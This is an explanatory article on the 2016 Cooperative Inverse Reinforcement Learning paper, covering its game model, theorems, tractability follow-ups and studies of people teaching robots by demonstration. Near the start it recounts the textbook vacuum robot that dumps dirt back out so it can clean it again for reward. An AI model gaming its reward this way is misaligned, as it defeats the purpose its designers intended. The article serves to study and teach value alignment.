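# Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning (2016): the paper, its results and its reception

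## A game in which only the human knows the goal

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working toward a shared goal that only the person knows. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed it in 2016 with his advisers Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents the model as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of getting an autonomous system to produce what people value. The model is a game with two players, a human and a robot, where "robot" can mean any artificial agent. Both players are rewarded according to the human's reward function, which the robot has to infer from the human's behaviour.

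*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) appeared as a preprint on 9 June 2016, according to its submission record, and was presented that December in Barcelona at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, then called NIPS. Between those dates, Berkeley launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) under Russell. CHAI's news item, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016), is dated 29 August, more than eleven weeks after the preprint. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, cited the paper as an example of the center's kind of research but dated its publication to August. Open Philanthropy (2016), which gave $5,555,550 over five years for the launch, named Russell's coauthors Abbeel and Dragan among his co-investigators and collaborators, and put value alignment through inverse reinforcement learning at the top of its list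 of possible topics.

### The wrong purpose

The paper's motivating warning comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) worried about machines that act too fast for people to intervene. He wrote that anyone who uses such a machine should check beforehand that its built-in goal is "the purpose which we really desire" and not just an imitation of it. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed to maximize productivity bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Just before the line quoted above, Wiener made a remark even closer to CIRL, that when two "agencies essentially foreign to each other" pursue a common purpose but communicate incompletely about it, the results will disappoint.

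Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors add an example from the AI textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig. A designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and the robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. The designer wrote down the wrong reward, and the robot did not malfunction. In answer to Wiener, Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors propose building machines that converge on the right purpose as they go along, instead of putting a specific purpose into them.

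### Planning, and planning in reverse

The standard model of planning is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, an agent observes the state of the world and picks an action. The action leads to a new state with fixed probabilities and brings a numerical reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

An agent in an MDP sees the whole state, but in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) it sees only part of it. The agent therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over what the rest of the state might be, and updates it as evidence comes in. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a software assistant that sees every click a person makes while navigating folders, but cannot see which folder the person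 is looking for. A good policy in a POMDP will sometimes give up immediate reward to learn something useful for later.

An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm takes observed behaviour and produces a reward function that would explain it. This is the reverse of planning, which takes a reward function and produces behaviour. IRL seems to offer a way around Wiener's problem, since the robot infers the purpose by watching people and nobody has to write it down.

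The 2016 paper raises two objections to using IRL as it stands. The first is that the robot adopts the human's reward as its own. In a June 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described a robot that watches someone's morning routine, infers the reward and naively optimizes it, washing its own face and trying to drink the coffee. The person would rather find the coffee ready after washing. He called the problem minor and said a small change to the formalism could fix it.

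He thought the other objection went much deeper. IRL assumes that the person acts purely for the reward in the task at hand, as though no robot were watching. People who know a robot is learning from them slow down, exaggerate, or show the case that matters. IRL does not account for this. Hadfield-Menell pointed out that under IRL a person cannot even use language to describe a goal to a system, and can only show the system how she would like it to talk.

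### The game

CIRL puts the human and the robot into one model. Hadfield-Menell's slides for *The Off Switch*, a talk on the same work, define an MDP as a list ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩ and a CIRL game as the longer list ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {R, Θ, P₀}, γ⟩, where the superscripts H and R mark the human and the robot. The right-hand column below fills in each item for an invented kitchen with enough water for one pot.

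| Item | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world, which both players see | Pot empty, pot of coffee, pot of tea |
| Aᴴ | The human's possible actions | Reach for the coffee tin, reach for the tea tin, do nothing |
| Aᴿ | The robot's possible actions | Brew coffee, brew tea, wait |
| T | Probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | Brewing coffee turns an empty pot into a pot of coffee |
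| Θ | The set of possible reward parameters; the true one is θ | Coffee or tea |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The reward, the same for both players | 10 for brewing the drink θ names, 0 for the other; minus 1 if the human reaches for a tin |
| P₀ | The prior: a probability distribution over the starting state and θ | Pot empty; coffee and tea equally likely |
| γ | Discount factor from 0 to 1, which shrinks later rewards | 0.9 |

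Before play starts, chance draws a state and a value of θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ, but the robot knows P₀ and so starts with the right probabilities for θ. In each round, both players see the current state and each picks an action. They then see each other's actions and receive the same reward, and chance picks the next state according to T. The players want to maximize the expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σₜ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)].

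The reward counts toward the robot's score, but the robot never observes it. Its policy can depend only on the history of states and actions, so its evidence about θ comes from what the human does. If it could observe the reward, it might be able to infer θ directly.

The human's teaching and the robot's learning follow from the shared reward, although the definition requires neither. In the kitchen example, if the human does nothing and the robot brews at once on a guess, their expected reward is 5. If the human loses 1 by reaching for the right tin while the robot watches, and the robot then brews what she reached for, they get −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. A mistake by the robot lowers the reward for both, so both gain when she informs the robot and it watches her.

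The two players' policies have to match, however. If she reaches for the tin while the robot is already brewing on a guess, the expected total falls to 4. If the robot waits and she does nothing, it is 4.5. When she does nothing and the robot guesses, either player would lose by changing alone, even though a better arrangement exists. The choice of gesture is also arbitrary, since reaching for the tea tin to mean "coffee" would score the same 8, provided the robot read it that way. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a paper from July 2026, states the general point that the robot's belief after an action depends on the human's whole policy, because the policy determines how likely she was to take that action under each goal.

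On the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan pointed out that a human who can type could solve the game by writing out her reward function and then doing nothing. Hadfield-Menell agreed, and called such a code extremely informative but brittle. If the robot decodes the message by different rules than the human used to encode it, there is no limit to how badly it may do, and in many codes a small error would make it minimize what she wants. Plain demonstration conveys less information, but it assumes only that people can do roughly what they want, so the robot's errors stay in some proportion to theirs.

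Sources differ on whether "assistance game" is another name for a CIRL game or a broader category. A progress report by CHAI (2020) described the assistance game as "originally" a CIRL game, as though only the name had changed. Hadfield-Menell uses "assistance game" for any game in which the person and the system share a goal that the person knows and the system must learn. He treats CIRL as a subclass designed as the "simplest base case". His usage is more useful because later games change the rules in ways that the 2016 definition does not allow.

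### Two neighbouring models

CIRL's closest forerunner is the hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues. It already includes most of CIRL's elements, including a person with a goal, an assistant that observes the world and the person's actions but not the goal, and a reward shared by both. The goal is drawn at the start of an episode and remains fixed. Unlike CIRL, the hidden-goal MDP includes the person's policy π in its definition, just as it includes the transition probabilities, and this policy "need not be optimal in any sense". The assistant's designer estimates π, initially assuming that people are close to rational, and then solves only for the assistant's best policy.

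In a hidden-goal MDP, the human is part of the environment. She can make mistakes, as real people do, but she cannot decide to be more informative because an assistant is there. CIRL solves for her policy together with the robot's, so teaching can appear in the solution. But a robot that follows its half of the best policy pair relies on the human to follow hers.

CIRL also resembles the principal–agent problem in economics. A principal, such as a company's owner, hires an agent, such as a manager, who has his own interests. The owner looks for a pay scheme under which the manager's self-interest serves the owner. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors borrow the vocabulary, calling the players "a human or principal" and "a robot or agent". But a CIRL robot maximizes only the human's reward, so the players differ in what they know but have no conflict of interest. This makes the mathematics much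 simpler. It also means that the game starts after the hard step of building a machine whose sole aim really is the human's reward.

### What the game takes for granted

The game has one human, who knows θ completely from the start, and θ never changes. Both players know the prior P₀. Hadfield-Menell acknowledged on AXRP that the real situation involves many people, rewards that change over time and a great deal of partial information.

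Before publication, a NIPS reviewer of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) found it "strange" that both players should know the prior distribution over θ, P₀, and suggested treating it as simply the robot's initial belief. That is a natural reading, but the human still needs to know what that belief is. She sees everything the robot sees, so if she also knows its initial belief, she can work out what it believes at any point and choose the action that will teach it most. Otherwise, she has to guess what it believed at the start.

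The paper leaves open where the prior should come from. In 2021, Hadfield-Menell said that it depends on the use. A company with a large user base could fit a prior to data, while someone checking a system for worst cases should take as broad a set of reward functions as possible. He thought much of the work on assistance games lacked a rigorous account of priors. He had also come to think that the set of candidate rewards matters more than the probabilities assigned to them, because a robot can recover from somewhat inaccurate probabilities but cannot learn a reward it never considered. His example was Facebook, whose systems had features for how much people engage with the site but none for how much they regret it.

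He called the assumption that θ is fixed and known to the human "wrong but perhaps useful". How wrong it is depends on what θ stands for. If θ is a person's welfare in the moral philosopher's sense, it may well be fixed, but it is doubtful that she can observe it, and its connection to her behaviour may be very complicated. If θ is how she feels from day to day, she plausibly knows it, but it changes. I find no reading of θ on which it is clearly both fixed and known to her.

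Later work dropped the requirement that the human know θ at the outset. Someone who has never tasted tea or coffee may pick tea just to try it, and a CIRL robot would wrongly take that as a preference. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this case with a multi-armed bandit, a row of slot-machine arms whose average payoffs the player can discover only by pulling them. In each round the human proposes an arm based on past pulls and payoffs. The robot sees the proposal and pulls that arm or a different one. The human then sees which arm the robot pulled and the resulting payoff, but the robot never sees the payoff.

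If the human most often proposes the arm with the best average so far, some robot policy can still bring the pair's average loss per round down to zero in the long run. The robot in the proof occasionally pulls every arm so that the human learns about them all, and otherwise pulls the arm she has proposed most often. Without this exploration, a robot that assumes the human already knows her preferences, and always pulls the arm she proposes most often, can leave the pair stuck on an inferior arm permanently.

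Chan and colleagues also ran simulations with four arms, 50 rounds and five kinds of simulated learner. Four of the five did worse with a robot that assumed they already knew θ than with no robot. One learner, which usually picks the best arm so far and occasionally a random one, gained 2.13 units of reward with a robot that modeled it correctly and lost 3.95 with the robot that assumed it knew θ.

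How well a learner did alone was a poor guide to how well it did with help. Alone, a learner that stays with an arm after a payoff and switches at random after a miss never stops wasting a fixed share of its pulls. But each arm it proposes shows the robot whether the last pull paid, so the robot can work out every payoff and play accordingly. With help, this learner's regret (the reward lost compared with always pulling the best arm) was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. The learners were all simple programs, though, and the arms' payoffs did not depend on any changing state of the world. Chan and colleagues left open how far the results extend to real people.

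## What the proofs show and how hard the game is to solve

To solve a CIRL game, a planner has to find two policies at once, and the value of each depends on the other. Planning problems in which teammates hold different information are called decentralized POMDPs, and general algorithms for them take doubly exponential time in the size of the problem. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (NIPS 2016) first proves that CIRL games are a much easier case, because the human has only one piece of private information, which never changes.

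### One coordinator in place of two players

A hypothetical coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not θ. In each round it gives the robot an action and the human a rule that lists one action for every possible θ. The human takes the action listed for her own θ. The coordinator sees her action and rules out every θ for which the rule prescribed a different one. In the kitchen example, the rule might be to reach for the coffee tin if she wants coffee and the tea tin if she wants tea, so the coordinator would learn which she wants from one gesture. If the rule were to do nothing in both cases, the coordinator's belief would not change.

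A single agent now makes all the decisions, with part of the state hidden, so the problem is an ordinary POMDP. Each hidden state combines a world state with a value of θ, so there are |S|·|Θ| hidden states, or 3 × 2 = 6 in the kitchen. By Theorem 1, such a POMDP exists for every CIRL game, and every policy pair has a counterpart in it that earns the same sum of discounted rewards. The construction comes from Nayyar and colleagues' 2013 work on decentralized control. In a general team problem, each player keeps collecting private observations, and the coordinator's hidden states have to include those growing histories. CIRL needs fewer hidden states because it has no such histories.

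An agent in a POMDP can act optimally using only its current belief, because two histories that lead to the same belief leave it facing the same future. The coordinator sees the world state, so its belief only has to cover θ. The robot sees everything the coordinator sees and can therefore hold the same belief. Therefore, some optimal policy pair depends on the past only through the current state and the robot's belief about θ.

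One of the NIPS (2016) reviewers thought the proof was either wrong or unclear, because the robot cannot simulate a coordinator whose decisions include a rule for the human. But the coordinator picks that rule using only shared information, so the robot can work out the rule without knowing θ. It cannot tell in advance which of the actions listed in the rule the human will take. Two other reviewers found the theory straightforward or not particularly deep, which seems fair, since the theory mostly consists of noticing that an existing construction fits.

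### Acting on the average goal

The other two theorems concern apprenticeship, a version of the game with two phases. The human and the robot take turns acting in the learning phase, and then the robot acts alone in the deployment phase.

Once deployment starts, the robot receives no more evidence about θ, so its belief stays fixed and its behaviour cannot vary with the true θ. The expected total reward from any policy is then an average over θ, so the robot can average the reward function first and plan for the result. If the reward is linear in θ, the averaged reward equals the reward at the average θ. The robot should therefore maximize reward as though θ equalled the mean of its belief, which is Theorem 2. This doesn't work in the kitchen example, where θ is either coffee or tea and has no mean, but the robot there can still average the rewards.

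The spread of the robot's belief therefore doesn't affect how it should act in deployment. Suppose θ runs from 0 to 1. A robot that is certain θ = 0.5 should behave the same in deployment as one that gives 0 and 1 equal probability. This would be a mistake while the human was still acting, because the second robot could gain a lot by waiting to see what she did.

### Paperclips and staples

IRL assumes that the human gives an expert demonstration, meaning behaviour driven purely by the task. Theorem 3 uses an example about office supplies to show that in some apprenticeship games, such a demonstration is not the human's best response to a robot that expects one.

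A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The human acts once and can make two staples, one staple and one paperclip, or two paperclips. The robot then acts once and can make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

An expert makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. She makes one of each only at exactly 0.5, where all three choices tie. A robot that expects this behaviour and sees two staples concludes that θ is uniform between 0 and 0.5, with mean 0.25. By Theorem 2, it compares 90 staples, worth 90 × 0.75 = 67.5, with 50 of each, worth 50, and makes the staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ = 0.5 and makes 50 of each, since 90 of either kind would be worth only 45. The human is therefore choosing between final totals of 92 staples, 51 of each, or 92 paperclips.

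| Human makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 2(1 − θ) | 90 staples | 90(1 − θ) | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 2θ | 90 paperclips | 90θ | 92θ |

When θ = 0.49, the human's expert choice is to make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot then makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she instead makes one paperclip and one staple, her items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 4.10 more than its 90 staples, and the total rises to 51.

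Making one of each is at least as good as making two staples when 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), or θ ≥ 41/92, and at least as good as making two paperclips when 51 ≥ 92θ, or θ ≤ 51/92. So she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. The robot has no reason to change its responses when she does this. Two staples now indicate a mean θ of about 0.22, and 90 staples remain the better choice for any mean below 4/9. Each policy is therefore a best response to the other. The derivation is correct, although a reviewer had complained that the submitted proof was not mathematically sound. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell's 2021 doctoral dissertation, gives the derivation in full.

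Teaching raises the average total only slightly. With expert demonstrations the average is 92 × 0.75 = 69. Teaching adds nothing outside the interval and at most 5 inside it, at θ = 0.5, so the average rises by 25/92 to about 69.27. Even if the robot knew θ from the start, the average would be only about 69.28. In this game the robot can already learn nearly everything it needs from the expert's choice, and teaching provides almost all of the small gain still possible. Theorem 3 establishes that there are games where teaching does better than expert demonstration, but how much it helps in a given task is an empirical question.

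Another reviewer asked whether the result depends on the two players having different actions. It does in this example, because if both had the human's options, or both had the robot's, the robot could infer exactly what to make from the expert's choice and she would have no reason to deviate. But different actions aren't always necessary. In the paper's grid simulations, both players have the same moves and instructive demonstrations still do better. The result depends on whether the demonstration that earns the most immediate reward also shows the robot what it will need later.

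"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" infers that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach rather than ones that maximize reward. This goes further than the theorem, which shows that users have an incentive to teach but not that they will notice it and act on it.

### The cost that remains

The coordinator's POMDP has few hidden states but very many actions, because each one includes a complete rule for what the human does at every value of θ. With 3 human actions and 10 possible values of θ, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such rules, and the planner has to combine each with every robot action. Adding an eleventh value of θ would triple the number of rules. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges that the reduced problem "still has a much larger action space" and might remain very challenging.

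*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor. Value iteration, a standard exact method for POMDPs, works backward from the last round and builds up conditional plans for the robot. In a cooking task, one such plan might be to prepare meat now, then bread if the human prepares bread, or tomatoes if the human prepares tomatoes. For each plan σ, the method stores the plan's value V from every combination of world state and θ.

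The human knows which combination is the real one. Once the robot's plan is fixed, so is its response to each thing she might do, and a planner can calculate what each of her actions would earn and keep only the best:

V(σ; s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ · max over aᴴ of Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) · V(σ[aᴴ]; s′, θ)

Here aᴿ is the robot's first action under σ, and σ[aᴴ] is the rest of the plan after the human does aᴴ. The planner makes this choice separately for each θ, so for a given plan and world state it compares 3 × 10 = 30 possibilities instead of 59,049 rules. It can still find the best policy pair, because every rule it skips has the human taking an inferior action given that robot plan, which the best pair never requires.

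Malik and colleagues tested the update on a cooking game in which the robot must work out which recipe the human wants. With two ingredients and two recipes, the standard method took 4.4 seconds and theirs took 0.07. With three recipes, the times were 394.5 seconds and 0.11 seconds. With four, the standard method ran out of memory, while theirs finished in 0.16 seconds. They also adapted approximate planners, which trade accuracy for speed, and solved one problem with around 10 billion states.

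The update also relaxes the original game's assumption that the human always picks the best action. It works with any known rule that sets the probability of each action according to its value. A common rule makes the probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and a higher β means fewer mistakes. This covers a person who sometimes makes mistakes, but she still has to value her actions correctly, including what the robot will do in response, so the model doesn't cover someone who misunderstands or ignores the robot.

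Solving larger games let Malik and colleagues examine the solutions. In one game, the human wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). The robot starts with the meat. If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she does nothing, because both recipes use bread and preparing it would be ambiguous. Waiting wastes a turn, but the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich because she would have prepared tomatoes for soup. In games with three ingredients, optimal human-robot pairs always made the right dish, whereas pairs that followed the IRL assumptions got it wrong up to half the time.

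The advantage depended on the human teaching the robot. In further simulations with four recipes, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time when the simulated human taught, even if she made random errors. When she did not teach, success fell to about 70% if she was otherwise rational and about 40% if she was not.

### Agreeing on what an action means

The best policy pair is the best the human and the robot could do if they agreed on both policies before the human learned θ. Agreement matters because a person can ask for a sandwich by standing idle in a kitchen only if the robot interprets it that way. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" acknowledges that computing this pair is not the same as solving the game in practice, because nobody can program the human. It leaves to future work how players choose among equally good pairs and how two independent players arrive at a matching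 pair at all.

They may also settle on a bad one, like the idle human and the guessing robot in the kitchen. In his dissertation, Hadfield-Menell uses the example of a robot that crosses different kinds of terrain to prove that mutual best responses can fall short of the best pair. Two goals are equally likely and differ only in whether lava is good or bad, but lava plays no part in the training map. The human has several equally good routes across that map, so she could use her choice of route to tell the robot about lava. But she has no reason to do so if the robot doesn't treat her choice as a signal, and the robot has no reason to treat it as one if she chooses without regard to lava.

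An arbitrary code, which Hadfield-Menell discussed on AXRP, is at the other extreme: it is informative but brittle. In his example, a person in a maze of three squares moves left and right to spell out her reward function in binary. Three moves distinguish eight possible goals, and longer sequences can convey a goal of any complexity. But there are 8! = 40,320 ways to match eight sequences to eight goals, and nothing about the maze favours any one of them. He joked that the code turns the original difficulty into "a preference specification specification problem", and doubted that it leaves the person at much less risk.

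He advised using equilibrium analysis of CIRL "carefully", and saw its main value in finding the limits of communication. The optimal pair of policies is more useful as an upper bound on what the robot can learn than as a prediction. If the robot would still be ignorant of something important under that pair, no better way of interpreting the human will help, and the designers need to arrange for more interaction before they deploy the system.

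One way to avoid an arbitrary code is to start with what a person would do anyway. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* applies this approach to a block-building game. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human adds one block before the robot adds another. The first target shape needs both new blocks at the side. The second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the human wants the first shape and places her block at the side. A literal robot assumes she is simply doing the task, but her move also suits the second shape. If the robot gave the first shape probability b before her move, it now gives that shape probability 2b/(1 + b). When b is under 1/3, the new probability is under 1/2, and the robot puts its block on top. She cannot prevent this, because placing her own block on top would rule out her shape immediately.

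A person who anticipated this robot and wanted the second shape would place her block on top, which is unambiguous and loses her no reward. A pragmatic robot, which expects her to think this way, can therefore take a block at the side to mean the first shape. Ordinary expert behaviour is a focal point here, a default that both players can find without discussing it. The paper proves that, for perfectly rational players, this single round of reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies whenever each goal has its own signal that can be sent without losing reward. The computing time then grows only in proportion to |Θ|·|Aᴴ|·|Aᴿ|. The office-supplies game does not meet this condition, because teaching at θ = 0.49 reduces the reward by 0.02. For assistance games in general, the same paper still describes planning as intractable while a robot is running, even with the 2018 improvement.

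### Learning a convention by playing

Two players who have agreed on nothing might still develop a convention through repeated play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with guarantees for this setting. Its game differs from CIRL in several ways. The preference θ can change from round to round, although the whole sequence is fixed before play. In each round, the human sees θ and acts once, then the assistant sees her action and responds once. No state of the world carries over to the next round. The assistant also sees the reward after each round, which a CIRL robot never does.

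The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. When each player runs its own algorithm, their average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of that pair's. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the remaining shortfall from that level per round halves when the number of rounds grows sixteenfold. If the players share a codebook from the start, so that the human can announce a change of policy with a string of actions, the same increase in rounds cuts the shortfall to a quarter.

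Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP. That would mean every problem whose solutions are quick to check has a fast randomized algorithm, which few computer scientists believe. To see why the problem is hard, suppose that the human has k buttons, the assistant has a long menu of dishes, and each dish satisfies some of the possible preferences. The assistant sees only which button the human presses, so it can serve at most k different dishes. Finding the best policies means finding the k dishes that together satisfy the most preferences. This is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage is NP-hard.

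A greedy method shows why the number is 1 − 1/e. It chooses the dishes one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most. Each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible menu, so after k choices the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of its original size, which is always less than 1/e.

The hardness proof also covers a single planner who chooses both policies, so the 63% limit does not come from learning separately. The proof uses a one-exchange game with θ drawn from a known distribution, which is in effect a very short CIRL game. So although Malik and colleagues removed one exponential factor, no efficient method is likely to solve every CIRL game, or even come close to the optimum in every case. This worst-case result still allows for easy special cases, such as the block-building game.

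The positive result also demands a lot of the human, whose algorithm has to plan for both players at once and change its plan only rarely, so that the assistant can keep up. The assistant's algorithm is simple. It keeps a separate record for each human action of which responses have worked well, and adapts when they stop working. If preferences could instead shift in reaction to the players' past choices, then in some games the average shortfall from the benchmark would stay large for any pair of separate learners, however long they played.

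## What simulations and studies with people show

Theorem 3 shows that a person can sometimes get more reward by teaching a robot than by doing the task as well as possible. The 2016 NIPS paper then tests this by simulating a larger game. A human steers a robot around a grid for the first half, and then the robot starts from a random square and acts alone.

Each square has 3 or 10 features, which are numbers that peak at certain points on the map and fall off with distance. Both players know where these points are. The reward for a square is a weighted sum of its features, and the weights make up θ. A point with a positive weight raises the reward of the squares around it, and one with a negative weight lowers it. Adding up the features along a path τ gives the path's feature counts, φ(τ).

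A robot that assumes an expert demonstration does best by reproducing the feature counts it saw. A human who knows this can pick a path partly for the counts it displays. The paper's rule for an instructive demonstration is to choose the path τ that maximizes

φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward earned on the path. In the second, φ_θ stands for the counts the robot would expect, on average, from someone with reward parameter θ, so the penalty grows as the path's counts move away from these. The constant η sets how much reward she will give up to be understood. Ideally, the penalty would be the reward the robot later loses by misreading her, but calculating that takes a lot of computation, so the squared distance is used instead.

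Suppose, using invented numbers, that each step on hill A is worth 1 and each step on hill B is worth 0.8. In ten steps she can stay on A, which gives counts of (10, 0) and a reward of 10, or visit both hills, which gives counts of (5, 3) and a reward of 7.4. If the robot would expect (5, 4) from someone with her preferences, the squared distances are 41 and 1. Each option's score is its reward minus η times its squared distance. At η = 0.1, staying on A scores 10 − 4.1 = 5.9 and visiting both scores 7.4 − 0.1 = 7.3, so she shows the robot both hills. If η were below 0.065, she would stay on A, as an expert would.

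Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors drew 500 values of θ at random and tried both expert and instructive demonstrations on each. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL, which gives every path some probability but gives more to paths that earn more reward. They measured the robot's regret compared with a robot that knew θ, the distance between the true and inferred rewards, and the difference between the behaviours those two rewards would produce. Instructive demonstrations beat expert ones on all three measures (F above 962 and p below .0001 each time). These differences are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the statistics do not measure the size of the benefit, and simulating more rewards would increase F further.

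A follow-up experiment varied λ, which sets how close to optimal the robot expects the human to be. Regret was lowest at intermediate values. At λ = 0, the robot expects random behaviour and learns nothing from watching the human. At very high λ, it expects the human to take the single best path, but many values of θ share the same best path, so the robot can't distinguish between them by watching her.

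Every "human" in these experiments was a program that could use the robot's learning rule when choosing what to demonstrate. The results therefore show what teaching could achieve if people did it this well, but they are not evidence that people do.

### Showing and doing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) provided some of that evidence in *Showing versus Doing*, which reports two online experiments with sixty people each. In the first, participants moved across a grid to one of three goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others earned one based on how well a partner who did not know the goal did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, one route indicated the goal less ambiguously than the other. Participants paid for their partner's performance took the less ambiguous route in an average of 1.82 of every 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those paid for reaching the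 goal.

The second experiment used coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty for stepping on it, which makes eight possible reward functions. People simply doing the task took efficient routes. Those demonstrating the task walked across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. Even a standard IRL algorithm learned the rewards better from these demonstrations than from the efficient routes.

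So people do teach by demonstration when they know someone is learning from them and have a reason to care. In both experiments the learner was supposed to be another person, so the results don't show that people would teach a robot the same way. People also taught in a way the model of teaching did not predict. It predicted no difference between the groups for the third goal, but the teachers swerved on the way there more often than the others did.

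### Whether a robot should expect teaching

If people teach, a robot might learn more by interpreting them as teachers. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, solved CIRL games on this basis, using models of decision-making and teaching from cognitive science. The human in their model makes occasional mistakes according to the exp(βQ) rule, and Q includes the benefit of the robot understanding her better. The robot uses the same rule to interpret her actions. This is circular, because Q depends on how the robot will interpret the action, and the right interpretation depends on Q. Their method works backward from the end of the game and finds, at each step, a choice rule and an interpretation that agree with each other.

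The method was tested on a cooking task with three ingredients and four recipes. The table gives the share of games in which the human and robot made the right dish.

| Simulated human | Robot and human follow IRL assumptions | Human teaches, robot is pragmatic |
|---|---|---|
| Very noisy (β = 1) | 24% | 29% |
| Noisy (β = 2.5) | 38% | 70% |
| Fairly reliable (β = 5) | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

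These are large gains, and Malik and colleagues later found similar ones. But no people took part, and the simulated cook behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot assumed she would. Other researchers had tested the cognitive models on people teaching people, which makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't show that it holds for people cooking with a robot.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when the assumption is wrong. A literal robot may meet someone who is teaching, and a pragmatic robot may meet someone who is just doing the task. They proved that the pragmatic robot's mistake is the worse one. Let U(H, R) be what a human and a robot earn together. Then

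U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The first inequality holds because the pragmatic robot is by definition the best response to a teaching human. The middle one holds because a teaching human has adapted to the literal robot and does at least as well with it as a literal human would. The last holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal human. The argument applies to any game with a shared reward, and the human can be irrational in many ways, provided that her attempt to teach does not make the outcome worse.

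A pragmatic robot does better with people who teach and worse with people who don't, so which robot to build depends on how many people teach, and how well. Milli and Dragan therefore tested each robot on the coloured-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected, by having it guess which of the eight reward functions the person had in mind.

As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot when both learned from the teachers, although that difference was not significant. The pragmatic robot's model of teaching had been fitted to these same demonstrations, and with simulated teachers who followed the model, the pragmatic robot did beat the literal one.

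Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the people asked to teach were not really teaching. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of them. When they simulated a population with that mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have outperformed the literal one at 90%, so the mix explains only part of the result. They attributed the rest to unidentified departures from the model.

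Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a model of people that blended teaching with ordinary behaviour. This model predicted the demonstrations far better, but the robot's guesses did not improve. They also constructed an example in which the model that predicts behaviour better is worse for inferring goals. In the example, goal 1 has led to action 1 twice and action 2 once, and goal 2 has led to action 2 twice and action 3 four times. Model A matches these frequencies exactly. Model B swaps the two frequencies for goal 2, so it predicts behaviour less well. But only action 2 is ambiguous, and given that action, B makes goal 2 twice as likely as goal 1, which matches the data, while A makes them equally likely. The probability of getting all nine goals right is 4/27 under B and 1/8 under A. (The paper prints 8/81 for B, which would reverse the conclusion, but this is an error in an exponent.)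 The example depends on a prior that treats the goals as equally likely, although goal 2 is twice as common in the data. It therefore proves that the problem can occur but does not show that it occurred with the tiles.

The evidence from people is limited. It comes from about thirty teachers, who worked in one kind of grid with a human learner in mind, and it measures how well the robot guessed the reward, not how much it then helped. Still, it tests the robot on real human behaviour, and the pragmatic robot did not show the advantage it had in simulations.

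### Blocks and corrections

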